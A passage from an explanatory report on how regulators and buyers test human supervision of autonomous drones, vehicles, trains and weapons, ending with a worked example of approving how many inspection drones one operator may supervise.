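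Outsiders can't tell how demanding the reviews are. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and for limits on waivers, which the Deputy Secretary can grant for urgent military need. Publishing the reviews in full would help an enemy, but the department could publish how many weapons it had reviewed, how many it had refused and how many reviews it had waived, without describing any of the weapons.

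### Civil permission to supervise from a distance

Under the FAA's existing Part 107 rules for small commercial drones, a pilot may fly only one aircraft at a time and must keep it in sight. A company needs a waiver for each restriction it wants lifted, and has to persuade the FAA that its plan is safe.

A proposed FAA rule, Part 108, would replace much of this with standing permission to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists package delivery, farming, surveying and public safety among the uses, at heights up to 400 feet and from sites with controlled access. Companies would need FAA approval for each area where they fly. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), lower-risk operations would need only a permit, with limits on aircraft weight, fleet size and the density of people below. Larger fleets and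 riskier areas would need a certificate, which would require a safety management system and a full training programme and bring more FAA oversight. The manufacturer would declare that the aircraft meets industry standards the FAA has accepted.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule puts little weight on the individual operator's skill. Each company would name an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the flights. Autonomy Global's *FAA’s Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes a shift from individual pilot licences to recurrent, role-specific training run by the company. DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the industry has come to "rely on technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight".

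Operators and industry groups objected that coordinators could give only high-level commands, which would remove the human backup and ground companies that depend on skilled pilots with direct control (DLA Piper, 2025). The main question is whether the aircraft are safe when nobody intervenes. If they are, testing coordinators adds little, and an unskilled person with a joystick might make things worse. But the FAA would then rely almost entirely on the manufacturer's declaration, which is only as good as the industry standards behind it. Those standards would have to cover faults that the aircraft cannot detect in itself, such as an iced-over camera or a wrong position. The companies' long records under waivers are useful evidence, though they come from flights in which a pilot could take over.

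The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final in early December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it had been under White House review since July and was due by 7 December.

In Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A developer therefore cannot rely on an attentive supervisor, as Uber did in Tempe, to meet the legal standard. The vehicle has to be safe without one, and the government must set safety principles at least as demanding as the standard of a careful and competent human driver. For journeys with no responsible person aboard, the Act provides for licensed companies with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems.

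The duty to detect problems requires more than responding to requests for help. A company like Waymo, whose staff wait for a car to request help, would have to show that it can also find a car that has failed to detect its own fault, though either software or people could do this. The Act leaves the details of licensing, including what companies must prove about their remote staff, to regulations. In 2025 the government aimed to have the full regime in place in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

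Since 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron ore trains in Western Australia. Controllers oversee them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The national rail safety regulator approved driverless operation that year. Australian law requires a railway to show that it has the competence and capacity to manage its risks, and its safety management system must cover human factors, fatigue and the competence of its safety staff. A train on a remote private railway is easier to supervise than a drone or a taxi, because it can't leave its track and can usually stop where it is.

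| Regime | Status | Evidence about operators |
|---|---|---|
| US drones, Part 107 waivers | In force | The company's case that its plan is safe |
| US drones, Part 108 | Under review in early December 2026 | Named roles and company training, with more oversight for riskier operations |
| UK automated vehicles | Act passed in 2024; full regime planned for the second half of 2027 | Regulations to decide; the licensed company must be able to detect and respond to problems |
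| Driverless trains in Western Australia | In service since 2018 | A safety management system covering competence, fatigue and human factors |

These regimes mostly judge the company that employs the operators. This suits a regulator with hundreds of applicants and few test staff, and it makes that company responsible for fatigue and staffing after the approval date. None of the regimes has a general pass mark for how often operators must catch a fault, so a buyer who wants one has to write it.

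### Faster routes to approval

Military buyers increasingly want evidence within weeks. They can give a prototype to ordinary soldiers and ask what goes wrong, make several suppliers compete on the same course, or send equipment to a war and track what happens to it. All three methods get equipment to real users much earlier than a traditional programme does.

Soldier trials are good for finding awkward controls and bad assumptions, if evaluators count errors as well as collect opinions. A competitive fly-off ranks suppliers fairly because they all face the same course on the same day. However, the winner may still perform poorly, and suppliers soon learn to design for the score.

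Wartime use tests a system against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, which no test range can do. Ukraine uses wartime results to guide purchasing. Units earn points for strikes they confirm on video and spend the points on more drones. This rewards equipment that works at the front, but it counts successes, and there is often no matching record of drones that vanished or mistakes nobody noticed. Most of the drones also have their own pilot, so the results provide little evidence of how many drones one operator could supervise.

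The Pentagon has made such evidence central to its plans for autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter in which the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". They also promised not to declare systems ready "on paper". The letter gave no start date for operational testing.

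Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons, signed two days earlier, makes the case for speed in more detail. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. If tests show a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the rest of the paperwork continues. They are to accept test results from other services, and may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The Pentagon reissued the memorandum in November as a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

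Much of this is sound. A base without a defence against drones is in danger every night, and even a perfect test report next year won't protect it now. Test results also become outdated when the enemy changes tactics monthly. The memorandum also includes a principle that advocates of human readiness would support, that delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the people, permissions and training they need. Reusing test results is riskier when they measure operators rather than hardware. A radar that works in one service will probably work in another, but reaction times measured with one service's crews after six weeks of training may not hold for another's after two.

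People who favour independent testing worry about who collects the evidence. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects a single task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. It also describes a Senate proposal for a robotics command with its own budget and authority to run operational tests. Testers in either organisation would be independent of the manufacturer and, as future users, would have good reason to want equipment that works, but they would also have their own deadlines. The Predator test showed how much an outside opinion can matter.

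Speed also depends on learning after fielding, where the signs are mixed. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them at an early stage. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said that their teams had identified risks with using the systems in operation. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that teaches staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts. An interim approval rests on thinner evidence than a full one, which is reasonable if someone monitors the system and collects the data that will confirm or end the approval.

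The balance between further testing and earlier use depends on the consequences of delay. For a base under attack, a delay of weeks matters. A company that wants to inspect power lines with fewer staff must keep paying the extra wages while it waits, and it can calculate that cost.

### A worked purchase: one operator for eight drones

Suppose an electricity company wants to inspect its pylons with 16 drones. They fly planned routes, photograph each pylon and alert an operator when they meet something they can't handle. The supplier claims that one operator can supervise eight drones, but so far only its own engineers have done so.

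The company starts with the queueing model. In early flights, a drone works alone for five minutes on average and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention, or about 45 seconds in wind.

| | Four drones | Eight drones |
|---|---|---|
| Calm day | Operator busy 35% of the time, average wait 10 seconds | 66%, 33 seconds |
| Windy day | 49%, 22 seconds | 84%, 83 seconds |

On a calm day, eight drones keep the operator busy just under 70% of the time, the level above which several studies found that performance falls. On a windy day, the operator's workload goes well over that level. Because the model leaves out the operator's skill and any faults that don't trigger a call, it isn't sufficient reason to refuse eight drones, but it does give the company a reason to test in wind.

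Next, the company writes down each claim it would have to believe and the evidence it would accept for it. It fixes the pass marks and the number of trials before seeing any results, because adding trials to a failed test until it passes would invalidate the stated confidence level.

| Claim | Evidence | Pass mark | Restriction if the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that loses its radio link stops safely by itself | Deliberate link losses on the company's own lines, with the software it will buy | 59 safe stops out of 59 | Fly only where a crew can see the drone |
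| One operator can keep up with the calls | Full missions in a simulator, with several drones calling at once | No drone waits longer than three minutes, the limit its battery reserve allows | Limit the fleet to the largest number that passed |
| Operators correct a straying drone in time when an alert sounds | 93 planted faults, in the simulator and outdoors | No more than one late correction | Fewer drones per operator, and no flights near roads or houses |
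| Operators notice faults that raise no alert | One silent fault for each of 20 operators who have not met one before | 18 operators notice within five minutes | Software checks every image, and the company repeats doubtful inspections |
| Simulator results hold outdoors | The same 20 operators in matching simulated and real flights | Average reaction times within 10 seconds of each other | Use the simulator only to compare designs, and set limits from outdoor results |
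| Ordinary staff can learn the job | Company staff who have taken only the standard course, with no help from the supplier | They meet the other pass marks | Only staff who took part in the trials may operate |
| Performance holds in wind, at night and late in a shift | Separate trials in each condition | The same pass marks | Daylight, tested wind speeds and short shifts only |
| The drones find damaged parts | Pylons with known defects, which climbers also inspect | At least as many defects as the climbers find | Keep the existing inspections running alongside |
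| The company will notice a decline | Logging and regular planted faults, ready before the first flight | One month's complete records from the trial period | Approval for three months only |

Few buyers will get all the evidence in the table. They can still buy a system under the restrictions in the last column, which gives one for each missing piece of evidence. The supplier can then see what evidence would remove each restriction. Some restrictions are a small burden, such as having software check the images, which would be sensible even if the operators did well.

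The company counts only each operator's first silent fault, so it needs 40 operators. It tests 20 supervising four drones and 20 supervising eight. All of them are its own staff or regular contractors. Each group also handles 93 faults with alerts. All the trials take place by day in light to moderate wind.

| Result | Pass mark | Four drones | Eight drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections in time after an alert | 92 of 93 | 92 | 84 |
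| Operators who noticed the silent fault within five minutes | 18 of 20 | 18 | 13 |
| Longest wait for an answer | 3 minutes | 1 minute 10 seconds | 4 minutes 10 seconds |

Supervision of four drones passes all three tests. Operators corrected 92 of 93 alerted faults in time, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that operators correct at least 95% of such faults in time. The true confidence is somewhat lower because each operator supplied four or five of the trials. With eight drones, operators corrected 84 of 93, which supports a claim of only about 84% with the same confidence.

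The gap in silent faults, 18 operators against 13, could be luck, as the supplier might object. If the number of drones made no difference, a gap at least that large in favour of four would turn up by chance about once in 16 tries. But the supplier has to show that eight drones are good enough, without the company having to prove that eight are worse than four, and 13 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate below one half.

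The pass with four drones is not strong evidence either, because 18 of 20 supports a rate of only about 72%. The company therefore accepts the silent-fault result with the software check as a second safeguard. Its written approval covers one operator supervising up to four drones in daylight, at the wind speeds tested, on lines away from towns, with software version 4 and four-hour shifts. The approval lapses after six months unless the company has reviewed the service records. The company can also record HRL 7 for those conditions, provided that the operators have done the full range of tasks with real drones.

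Approval for eight drones is deferred rather than refused, and the supplier gets a list of the tests it has to pass. The longest waits probably came when several drones called at once, so the supplier might sort calls by urgency, or let a drone skip a difficult pylon and return to it later. The company could try six drones in the meantime, but six would need their own trials, because a pass at four and a failure at eight do not show where the limit lies between them.

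While the company waits, it needs four operators on a shift instead of two to supervise 16 drones. If an operator costs $80,000 a year, the two extra people cost $80,000 over a six-month delay. Suppose the drones together fly 16,000 hours in those six months, and a fault needs prompt correction once every 200 hours. Of those 80 faults, about one would be corrected late with four drones per operator, and about eight with eight drones per operator. The company is then paying a little over $11,000 for each late correction it avoids. The delay is probably worth that if a late correction usually means a wrecked drone or a damaged line, but if it usually means a repeated photograph, the company may have set its pass mark too high.

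In the United States, the company would also need the FAA's permission. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects Part 108 to transform infrastructure inspection, among other uses. If the FAA allowed eight drones per operator, the company could still limit each operator to four, since the permission sets a maximum and the company knows more about its own staff.

### Changes that reopen the decision

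The approval should list the changes that require new tests. If it doesn't, whoever wants a change decides whether to retest, usually when there is no time for a trial.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| More drones per operator | All the operator trials, at the new number |
| A new alert, or a different order for waiting calls | Corrections after alerts, and the longest wait |
| Drones act unless vetoed, where they used to ask for approval | All the operator trials, including whether operators can use the veto in time |
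| New behaviour when a drone loses its link or meets an obstacle | The drone alone, then the operators' corrections |
| Image software that raises fewer false alarms | Silent faults, with operators who have used the new version for some weeks |
| A second type of drone in the same fleet | Full missions with the mixed fleet |
| Night flights, towns or stronger winds | The operator trials in that condition |
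| Longer shifts, a new duty or a shorter training course | Full shifts, including the last hour |
| A serious accident, or a falling score on planted faults | Return to fewer drones while the company finds the cause |

Software releases that change none of these need only automated tests of the drones. The company should still review the releases together every few months, because ten small changes to a display can add up to a new display.

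The row on shifts and duties is the easiest to forget because it involves no engineering. When Uber removed the second employee from its test cars and gave the note-taking to the driver, the cars' software did not have to change. A manager who had written the approval with only engineers would have had no reason to order a new test.
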